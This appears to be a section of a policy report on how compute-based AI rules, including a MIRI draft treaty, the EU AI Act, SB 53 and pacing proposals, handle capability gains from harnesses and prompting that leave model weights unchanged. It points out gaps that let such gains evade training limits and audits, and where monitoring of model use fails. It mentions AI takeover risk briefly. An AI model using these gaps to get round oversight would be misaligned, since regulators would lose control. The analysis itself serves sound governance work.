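On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the smaller models gained about three times as much as the largest, whereas in the business tests the weakest model, Ministral, gained least. The two results are compatible because even GPT-5.4 nano solves over a third of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in the generic harness. It is well above the minimum ability needed to benefit, and probably in the range where stronger models gain less. The SWE-Bench Pro result calls for some caution because agents could find the solutions online.

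### How harness functions move into the model

Training can make a model do by default what a harness previously had to instruct it to do. Suppose a harness tells the model to test every fix. The developer can collect the successful runs, delete the instruction from the records and train the next model on what remains. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without such records, because it makes testing more likely if runs that include a test succeed more often. Either way, s rises and the instruction adds less.

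In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, McAteer (2026) argues that as models improve, engineers repeatedly delete the parts of the harness they no longer need. In 2022, the ReAct loop existed only as a prompt. In 2023, AutoGPT gave models long tasks before they were reliable enough to handle them. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, and in February 2025 Claude Code gave control of the loop back to the model, with more success than AutoGPT.

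This is an essay rather than an experiment, and the causes of the gains are hard to separate because models and harnesses improved together. McAteer quotes Lukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, who found it hard to say whether new harnesses, post-training or new base models had made agents so much better in the winter of 2025. Still, the ARC-AGI-3 results fit the argument, because GPT-6 Astra did slightly better in a simple harness than in the ones it built for itself.

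Some functions can't move into the weights. A model can learn when to run a command, but the harness still has to run it. Training also can't supply a customer record that doesn't exist yet. The model can learn to request such records, but the harness has to retrieve them.

Stronger models can also make new functions worthwhile. In the business tests, no successful harness used sub-agents. Yang and colleagues suspect that small models can't keep track of sub-agents' work, though a stronger model may be able to. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took 10,000 agents, and a harness for coordinating them would be useless to a model that can't manage a single agent. Each such function starts a new curve of gains at a higher level of ability. The total gain from harnesses will therefore shrink only if training builds old functions into models faster than people find new ones, and it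 is unclear which is faster.

### Whether a harness can let a model skip generations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that enhancements after the main training run are unlikely to let a model "skip multiple generations" of compute scaling and match models trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Their reasons are that Davidson and colleagues, in their survey, estimate typical gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute, and that some enhancements work better with larger models.

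At Heim and Koessler's growth rate of about fourfold a year, a 5- to 20-fold gain equals about one to two years of growth in training compute. A 100-fold gain would equal more than three years. The survey's figures therefore imply that a model can be somewhat more capable than its training compute suggests, but not several generations ahead.

Results on varied tasks mostly support the claim. On every benchmark in Lin and colleagues' tests, the weakest of the three agents scored at least 18.6 points below the strongest, even when the weakest had its best update and the strongest had its worst. On SWE-bench Verified, an update nearly doubled Qwen3-235B's score to 40.0%, but Haiku scored 66.0% without one.

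On narrow tasks, however, small models with adapted harnesses beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemma scored 98.1% to Gemini's 85.7% at writing website tests, and Qwen3-Coder scored 96.7% to Gemini's 86.7% on stock alerts. Gemini's training compute isn't public, so it is unclear how many model generations these gains are equal to. The comparison is also uneven because Gemini had only a generic harness and designed the small models' harnesses, so their scores partly reflect its ability.

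These wins also depend on the tasks being repetitive. The adapted models scored lower on tasks whose steps varied more, with a rank correlation of −0.96 over the seven tasks. When Yang and colleagues added more kinds of workflow to two of the tasks, the average score fell from 89.1% to 68.0%. Gemma stayed 21 points behind Gemini at restructuring code and 31 points behind at managing a website, although the website gap is probably overstated because the test included only tasks that a frontier model could solve.

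Automatic checking can also let a small model outperform one trained with far more compute. It let the smaller AlphaCode model beat a model trained with about 100 times as much.

The argument that enhancements favour larger models holds only on the rising side of the curve. In the CAIS results, switching GPT-5.4 and nano from the generic harness to Codex cut GPT-5.4's lead from 13.1 points to 2.6. Nano in Codex also beat GPT-5.4 in the generic harness. A developer with a weaker model can therefore catch up by improving its harness, if the stronger model's developer doesn't do the same.

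Current evidence supports the no-skipping claim for general ability, but not for every task. This matters for safety because a model far below a compute limit could still match a much larger model at a particular dangerous task if the task is repetitive or its results are easy to check.

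## A draft treaty that counts only parameter changes as training

Whether a limit on training covers gains from a harness depends on how its drafters define training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines it as including only processes that change an AI's parameters. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would ban large training runs worldwide, but a developer could keep improving the harness around an existing model for years without starting a training run.

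### What counts as a training run

In Article II, If Anyone Builds It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". The examples include pre-training (the first long run on general data), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's treaty then sets the limits:

| Compute used in the run | Rule |
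|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | no report needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | the country reports the run beforehand to a new international agency |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if it is post-training | banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |

The agency can make exceptions, such as for medical technology. The draft treaty counts any training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, even a very long run. The drafters call many of their numbers best guesses.

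The phrase "other search/learning methods" means that a training run doesn't need gradients. In the toy model from the first section, the weight w starts at 2 and the squared error is 9. Someone could try 1.9, which gives an error of 10.89, and 2.1, which gives 7.29, then keep 2.1. This search uses no gradient, but it counts as training because it changes the weight. However long it runs, a search that rewrites a prompt or a program doesn't count as training.

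The explicit exclusion is in a separate definition, of "methods used to create frontier models", which covers network designs, training data and training algorithms, but not "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty uses this term to set which research to restrict. The agency could therefore ban work on better training algorithms but not on better prompts. The treaty doesn't mention harness code, but that doesn't change parameters either.

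Article I bans superintelligence "by any means", and the treaty's definition of AI is broad enough to include a model together with its harness. A superintelligent system built around frozen weights would therefore be illegal, but it would be hard to notice in time. If a developer exceeds the limits in Article IV without permission, the treaty's members can assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. Someone who only improves harnesses exceeds no limit, so other countries would need separate evidence of what that person is building.

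### The earlier cases under this wording

None of the frozen-weight gains in earlier sections would count as training, but most have a close relative that would:

| Case | Not a training run | A training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | a prompt with worked steps | reinforcement learning that builds in the habit |
| Kalamang | the grammar book in the prompt | an hour of fine-tuning on the book's sentence pairs |
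| Coding harness | SWE-agent or Codex around a fixed model | training a model on successful runs |
| ARC-AGI puzzles | 8,000 programs per puzzle | fine-tuning on each puzzle's examples |
| Saved notes | ACE's playbook | fine-tuning on the records behind the notes |
| AlphaEvolve | evolving a program with a fixed model | TTT-Discover, which adapts the weights during the search |
| Harness search | GEPA, Meta-Harness | GRPO |

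GEPA and GRPO give the clearest comparison, because Agrawal and colleagues ran both on the same small model and the same benchmarks. GEPA's rewritten prompts raised the average score more than GRPO's weight changes did, but only GRPO would be a training run under the draft treaty. Even the GRPO run would be too small to report. If each of its 24,000 attempts per benchmark ran to 10,000 tokens, generating and training on them would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/600 of the reporting limit.

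Running AlphaEvolve's matrix program isn't training, even though the program uses gradients, because it doesn't adjust an AI's parameters. If AlphaEvolve searched for a better training method, its evaluator might train a small model for every candidate. A thousand such runs at 10²⁰ FLOP each would total 10²³ FLOP, but each run would be a hundred times too small to report. Article VIII would probably cover this search anyway, since its goal is a better way to create models. The faster code that AlphaEvolve wrote for training Gemini could fall under the same article.

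Developers can also leave every original weight alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The definition of a training run should cover this, because the adapter becomes part of the AI and the process optimizes its parameters, even though it doesn't literally "change the parameters of a trained model". A prompt that only acts like a weight change, as in Dherin and colleagues' proof, would still fall outside the definition.

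### Later versions of the draft

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a revised version of the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They kept the limits, the definition of a training run and the words "such as prompting", but made approval stricter. In the book's version, a country may go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. In the revised version, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both give written approval for any run above 10²² FLOP.

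The revised draft also changes the research restrictions in Article VIII, which now refer to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems". No article now uses the term whose definition excludes prompting, so the exclusion remains among the definitions but no longer has any direct effect.

It is unclear whether harness research would now be legal. The methods on the new list are all for training, but the list isn't complete, and the article covers any research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that the ban needs to include better algorithms for inference as well as for training. They exempt research on specific applications that doesn't improve general abilities, so a harness for processing invoices would probably be allowed, while a much better general-purpose agent might not be.

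MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* repeats the limits and the new wording on training methods but doesn't mention prompting. It is a short, informal summary of a report of more than fifty pages, so the omission doesn't mean MIRI has dropped the exclusion.

### Models that already exist

The treaty would stop people from creating powerful new weights, but they could keep improving the models they already have. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, so governments can't realistically stop people from using them. Governments could still stop large modifications, so the draft limits post-training separately.

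GPT-OSS-120B is one of these models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its training, which is five times the limit, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. But anyone with a copy could keep using it and put it in a better harness. A developer would not have to report anything to repeat the 16-point gain on SWE-bench Verified that Lin and colleagues got from an updated harness.

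Some fine-tuning would be legal too. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is 2% of the compute used to train GPT-OSS-120B. At least seven of the eleven weight-changing techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey used a smaller share. The limit also applies to each run separately, and neither draft has a rule for adding up several runs on the same model.

A ban on large training runs would probably make frozen-weight methods more attractive. Owners could still run existing models on their chips in monitored data centres, so they could switch chips from training to repeated attempts or searches for harnesses. It is unknown how much more capable this could make a model. The experiments in earlier sections mostly lasted hours or weeks, while Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt that could last decades.

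The paper proposing the treaty argues for restricting research because AI improves through both more compute and better algorithms, and limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. The same argument applies to harnesses, which can improve a model's performance without changing its weights. The paper warns that an innovation that makes much better use of inference would be a major risk to the agreement, and that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. Yet under Article XIII, the agency can require tests only for models that come from declared training, so it might have no power to demand a new test of an old model that nobody has retrained.

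### The case for drawing the line at weights

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Compute is easier to define and measure, and using a lot of it takes equipment that is hard to hide. Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. They calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the higher figure in under three hours, but satellites can spot a building of that size.

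The limit on post-training is less secure. At the same speed, 16 unmonitored H100s would reach the 10²³ limit in about 73 days, so a patient group could exceed it in secret.

A harness search needs far less compute. By the earlier estimate, Lee and colleagues' largest setting would use about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly two hours on those 16 chips. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, the search would take less than a day. Counting it as training would make no difference under the current limits. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover small experiments on hardware that governments don't plan to monitor.

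Inspectors also have a practical way to separate training from ordinary use. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables can run models but not train large ones. But a harness search would look much like a busy chatbot service to an inspector who measures electricity and network traffic. To find it, inspectors would have to read prompts and outputs, including those of ordinary customers.

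Every user also prompts models, and no government could reasonably require a report whenever a programmer pastes a faulty function into a chatbot. On varied tasks, a better harness usually improves performance less than replacing a weak model with a much stronger one, which is another reason to limit the weights first.

The argument depends on existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, these models didn't obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. That is harder to maintain now, because Claude models have since redesigned the harnesses of other models, and an unreleased OpenAI model has fully solved more than 200 open maths problems. Scher and colleagues accept that if people could cause a catastrophe just by running a model, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with more invasive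 measures. A weight-based limit is easy to enforce, but it protects people only if the treaty takes effect while existing models are still safe in any harness that someone might build.

### How European and Californian law count training

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Neither law is as clear as the draft treaty that only parameter changes count as training.

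Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise. That makes it a model with systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the risks. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, the total includes compute for methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". One of the recital's examples is generating synthetic data, which involves running a model without changing its weights.

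The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two definitions. The narrower one counts only parameter updates and helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose, with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Under the broader one, used to decide whether a model has systemic risk, developers should generally count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

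In Orrick's summary, SB 53's list of what counts ends with "other material modifications". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it. The earlier items in this list, such as fine-tuning, all change weights, so a new prompt or harness probably wouldn't count, although a lawyer could argue that it should.

| Text | Threshold | Words that decide what counts | Does harness work count? |
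|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²⁴ | "optimizes an AI's parameters" | no |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" | unclear before release, probably not afterwards |
| Commission's guidelines, general-purpose test | 10²³ | "directly contributing to parameter updates" | no |
| Commission's guidelines, systemic-risk test | 10²⁵ | "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities" | possibly |
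| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | "other material modifications" | probably not |

Under the Commission's wider definition, whether forward passes count depends on what the developer does with the output. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If an agent makes 100 attempts at a customer's task and submits the best one, none of the compute counts, because the model is already in use.

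It is less clear whether harness work before release counts. A developer could argue that a better harness improves the system rather than the model. The Commission also leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. That exception fits an engineer who studies failed runs and rewrites the harness, but it doesn't obviously fit Meta-Harness, where another AI agent does that work.

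The AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A developer who disputes a classification should give evidence about what the model can do. The Commission strongly advises that this evidence include the tools and context length the model is likely to have, which are features of the harness.

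Counting harness work as training would rarely push a model over a compute threshold. A search like Lee and colleagues' would use about 0.001% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, however much it improved the system.

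## Ways for rules to take account of frozen-weight gains

Adding harness work to a model's training total would change almost nothing, so lawmakers who want to cover frozen-weight gains need another method. They could lower the training limit to leave a margin, test models in strong harnesses, regulate how people run models, or cap the compute that companies spend on improving AI. There is also a case for leaving these gains uncovered, because better training methods weaken compute limits too.

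### Lowering the training limit

The simplest change is to divide the training-compute limit by the gain lawmakers expect from enhancements. If enhancements are worth 5 to 20 times the training compute, as Davidson and colleagues estimated in their survey, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can match one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the tasks concerned. To keep enhanced models no more capable on those tasks than an unenhanced 10²⁴ FLOP model, lawmakers would have to lower the limit to between 5 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

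If someone spends 10,000 times the usual compute on a task, Ord's 0.7 rule for converting inference compute into training compute gives a far bigger margin, a factor of about 630 (10^(4 × 0.7)).

| Assumed gain | A 10²⁴ FLOP model performs like one trained with | Limit that offsets the gain | Time to reach that limit on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 5 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²³ | 146 days |
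| 20 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²² | 37 days |
| 630 | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 28 hours |

The last column uses the chip speed from Scher and colleagues' calculation. Their draft lets people own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, which is fairly safe if those chips would take two years to exceed the compute limit, but not if they would take five weeks. A lower limit would therefore force governments to monitor much smaller groups of chips. It would also ban some small models, such as the European Commission's example, which has only 3.8 billion parameters but took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train.

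Lawmakers would also need a single factor for all tasks, but none exists. With PaLM, the same chain-of-thought prompt was equivalent to multiplying training compute by roughly 200 on one set of maths problems and by 0.9 on another. A coding loop has no compute-equivalent figure. Using a factor large enough for the first set of problems would ban models that gain almost nothing on most tasks. An average factor would be too small for narrow, easily checked tasks, where small models come closest to large ones.

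A margin can also count the same gain twice. If lawmakers chose 10²⁴ after seeing what models of that size do in good harnesses, their limit already accounts for those harnesses, and only later improvements need a margin.

No margin helps with models that already exist, since a lower limit wouldn't stop anyone from building better harnesses for them.

### Testing models in strong harnesses

A regulator could measure what the finished system can do instead of converting gains into FLOP. The developer or an outside tester would test the model on dangerous tasks in the best harness available, and repeat the tests as harnesses improve. This works for both old and new models, whether a gain came from a prompt, a tool or more training.

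The choice of harness can determine the result of a test. Qwen3-8B never answered the *Blow Out* question in one harness and nearly always did in another, so a tester who had only the first would have concluded that the model couldn't answer it.

A weak harness can also delay a warning. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted the scores of the best agents with a basic harness and with optimised prompts, tools and code. It forecast that optimised agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 and basic ones in January 2028. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecast dates were December 2026 and June 2027. If a score of 90% triggered a rule, a regulator using the basic harness would be 22 months late on SWE-bench Verified and six months late on Cybench.

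These forecasts were made in February 2025 from few models, and the gap they predicted for coding now looks much too wide. Apollo Research expected scores of 54% with a basic harness and 87% with an optimised one in January 2026. But Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 74.2% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and 76.2% in Google's own harness. For coding, a simple loop that works may be good enough for a safety test.

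Other kinds of task could be different. Apollo Research suspects that its forecast gap on Cybench was narrower because people had optimised less for that benchmark. If so, the published scores are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get out of the same model.

The tests take little time and money compared with training. Running o3 on 50 coding tasks cost $586 in one of the earlier studies, and a typical Meta-Harness search takes a few hours. But the tester has to keep some tasks out of any such search. Overfitting explained about half of the average gain in Ding and colleagues' audit, so searching on the test tasks could make a harmless model look dangerous.

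Testing can't rule out a better harness next year. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model or add safeguards after a bad result. If it has published the weights, nobody can remove a danger that a later test finds. Open models therefore need a margin before release, measured in test scores instead of FLOP. Working coding harnesses usually score within about 10 points of each other, so a regulator might require an open model to score at least 10 points below the danger level. That margin wouldn't cover a new tool that makes a previously impossible task possible.

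### Conditions on running models

In 2025, Ord suggested a threshold with two levels. It would cover all models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and any above a lower level, such as 10²⁴, whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. At the time, this would have separated the new reasoning models from the rest. Leading developers now train nearly all their models to reason, so the lower level would work much like an ordinary threshold of 10²⁴. Ord concedes that the scheme is more complicated and less clear-cut than a single threshold.

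A stricter rule could add the compute spent on each use of a model to the compute spent training it. But then the same model could be legal for one customer and over the limit for another who runs it for longer. Ord objects that regulators would have to identify dangerous uses, when compute thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models. Someone might spend 100,000 times the normal compute on a handful of important tasks while everyone else used the model normally, and a regulator could find that person only by monitoring every user.

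Part of the technology for this exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Fifteen of them build on something that a major provider already uses commercially. However, the top rating means only that the underlying technology is in use, not that it would be reliable enough for a regulator.

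The ratings also assume a cooperative company and users with low to medium capabilities. Ansari finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into a model, but controls on the platform around it may survive. The ratings come from evidence on four commercial providers, so they don't cover someone running an open model at home. They are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

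Ansari discusses extending identity checks, like those that banks make, from people who rent chips for training to people who run models. Training customers are few, large and easy to identify, and their jobs last a long time, whereas inference consists of very many small requests, many of them from other programs. Checking what these requests are for would mean reading private prompts, which is much more intrusive than recording that a company has rented a data centre for three months.

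Inference compute is also a poor measure of how much a harness has helped. Continual Harness improved its strongest model's results while cutting the cost, and ReasoningBank's notes raised scores while shortening attempts. A limit on inference compute would apply to the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, but it would miss gains that come from a good set of notes.

The need for more inference already partly restricts the gains that such a limit does catch. Ord points out that a system that needs 100 times as much inference can do only 1% as many tasks at once on the same chips. A thief who stole the weights would also have to pay for that inference. Conditions on inference are therefore most useful for a few enormous jobs that require a large data centre and someone to pay for the computing.

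### Capping the compute spent on improving AI

Several proposals from November 2026 would limit a company's spending on AI progress, whether or not any weights change. Under the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs into "capabilities" and other work, and publishes each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor checks the figures. In the paper's example, capabilities work falls from 66% of the company's compute to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

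Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. Their main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, preparing data, training more capable models, and running existing models inside the company to help with any of these. The last example covers frozen models, so if a company's agents spend a week improving its training code, their compute counts even though nobody has updated a weight. Dean and Larsen admit that it is hard to define capabilities work precisely.

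Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that would really slow AI progress if companies had to cut back on the activities it covers, that companies can't escape by relabelling their work, and that experts would apply in much the same way. Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three conditions. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it leaves compute for safety research and lets outsiders keep using the models. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

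Their definition of capabilities work excludes "narrow product development", although they suggest dropping this exemption if it proves too hard to judge. Harness work could be exempt or not, depending on the harness. One that processes invoices for a single customer looks like a narrow product. A general coding harness that a company sells, and that its own researchers also use to build the next model, doesn't, and the preference for overcounting is a reason to count it as capabilities work.

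The classification might make little practical difference, because Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. By the earlier estimate, a harness search in Lee and colleagues' largest setting would take about two hours on 16 H100s, or 32 chip-hours. A company with 100,000 H100s has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks, so the search would use about a millionth of them. Even a cap of 1% of those chip-hours would allow thousands of searches.

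Ignoring small jobs makes sense for training, where large gains usually take large experiments, but not for harnesses, where a few hundred lines of code can sometimes add tens of points to a score. Dean and Larsen suggest auditing the non-capabilities category by describing a random sample of about 30 projects, chosen in proportion to their compute. A harness search misfiled there would almost never be picked, because it would use so little compute.

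The plan would also give customers 2.7 times as much compute. If they used all of it for longer attempts at the same tasks, Ord's rule implies an effect like doubling the training compute (10^(0.43 × 0.7) ≈ 2). The plan itself would cause this frozen-weight gain, but it is small compared with the gains that slower research could prevent.

In a post presenting the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development) by a year. They call this a rough estimate and aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan. They also think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

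Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, explains that limits on inputs such as compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks companies could game them fairly easily. Leicht would combine them with safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and with limits on the speed of progress. Companies may provide some of the data these limits require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to check such figures.

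Cutting capabilities research may add little safety beyond what can be gained by moving compute from customers to safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces that to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one more percentage point. These figures come from a model economy and depend on guesses about how quickly safety research yields results. Still, they favor moving compute away from customers, while Dean and Larsen's plan gives customers most of the compute it frees.

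### Keeping the line at weights

The remaining choice is to regulate training and accept that harnesses will improve. Its defenders can point out that harnesses are only one reason training compute predicts capability only loosely. Ansari lists four known ways around a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more inference, which is the only one that leaves the weights unchanged.

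Ordinary progress in training also weakens the link. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public data and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44, more than twice the top of the survey's 5 to 20 range. By 2025, a limit fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP since 2019 would have allowed scores that originally took 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

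That figure comes from runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and fairly easy benchmarks, and Patel and Han think better data might help large models less. But frontier models provide similar evidence. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and an author of the 2020 paper behind the rule of six, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* also reports, and some of them advanced the frontier. If those totals include everything that California counts, some of the most capable models are below the state's threshold for reasons unrelated to harnesses.

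One response is to limit how low a model's pretraining loss can go, instead of counting FLOP. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this limit in November 2026. Better data and algorithms lower the loss, so the limit would account for both. Developers could also reach it quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

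Kaplan objects that this measure ignores reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would push developers towards getting more out of reinforcement learning, and by the same logic towards better harnesses, which don't affect the loss.

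How much the gap matters depends on the rest of the law. Lawmakers in California and the EU have to revise their thresholds anyway as training methods improve, and they can allow for harnesses when they do. But the draft treaty would also restrict research on training methods. If that worked, progress in training would slow while people kept improving harnesses, so frozen-weight gains would make up a growing share of the remaining progress. The argument that harnesses are just one gap among several is therefore weakest for the treaty, which excludes them more clearly than the other texts do.

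Widening the definition of training to include changes to prompts would create a worse problem, because a translator who pastes a word list into a prompt would count as training an AI. Exempting small amounts of compute would protect such users, but it would also exempt most of the harness searches that the wider definition was meant to cover.

A duty to test avoids this problem because it applies to whoever develops or offers a powerful model and leaves users free to write any prompts they like. Regulators could keep the weight-based line to decide which models, including existing ones, need testing, and repeat the tests in new harnesses. If an open model's developer has gone out of business, a public body would probably have to pay for retesting.
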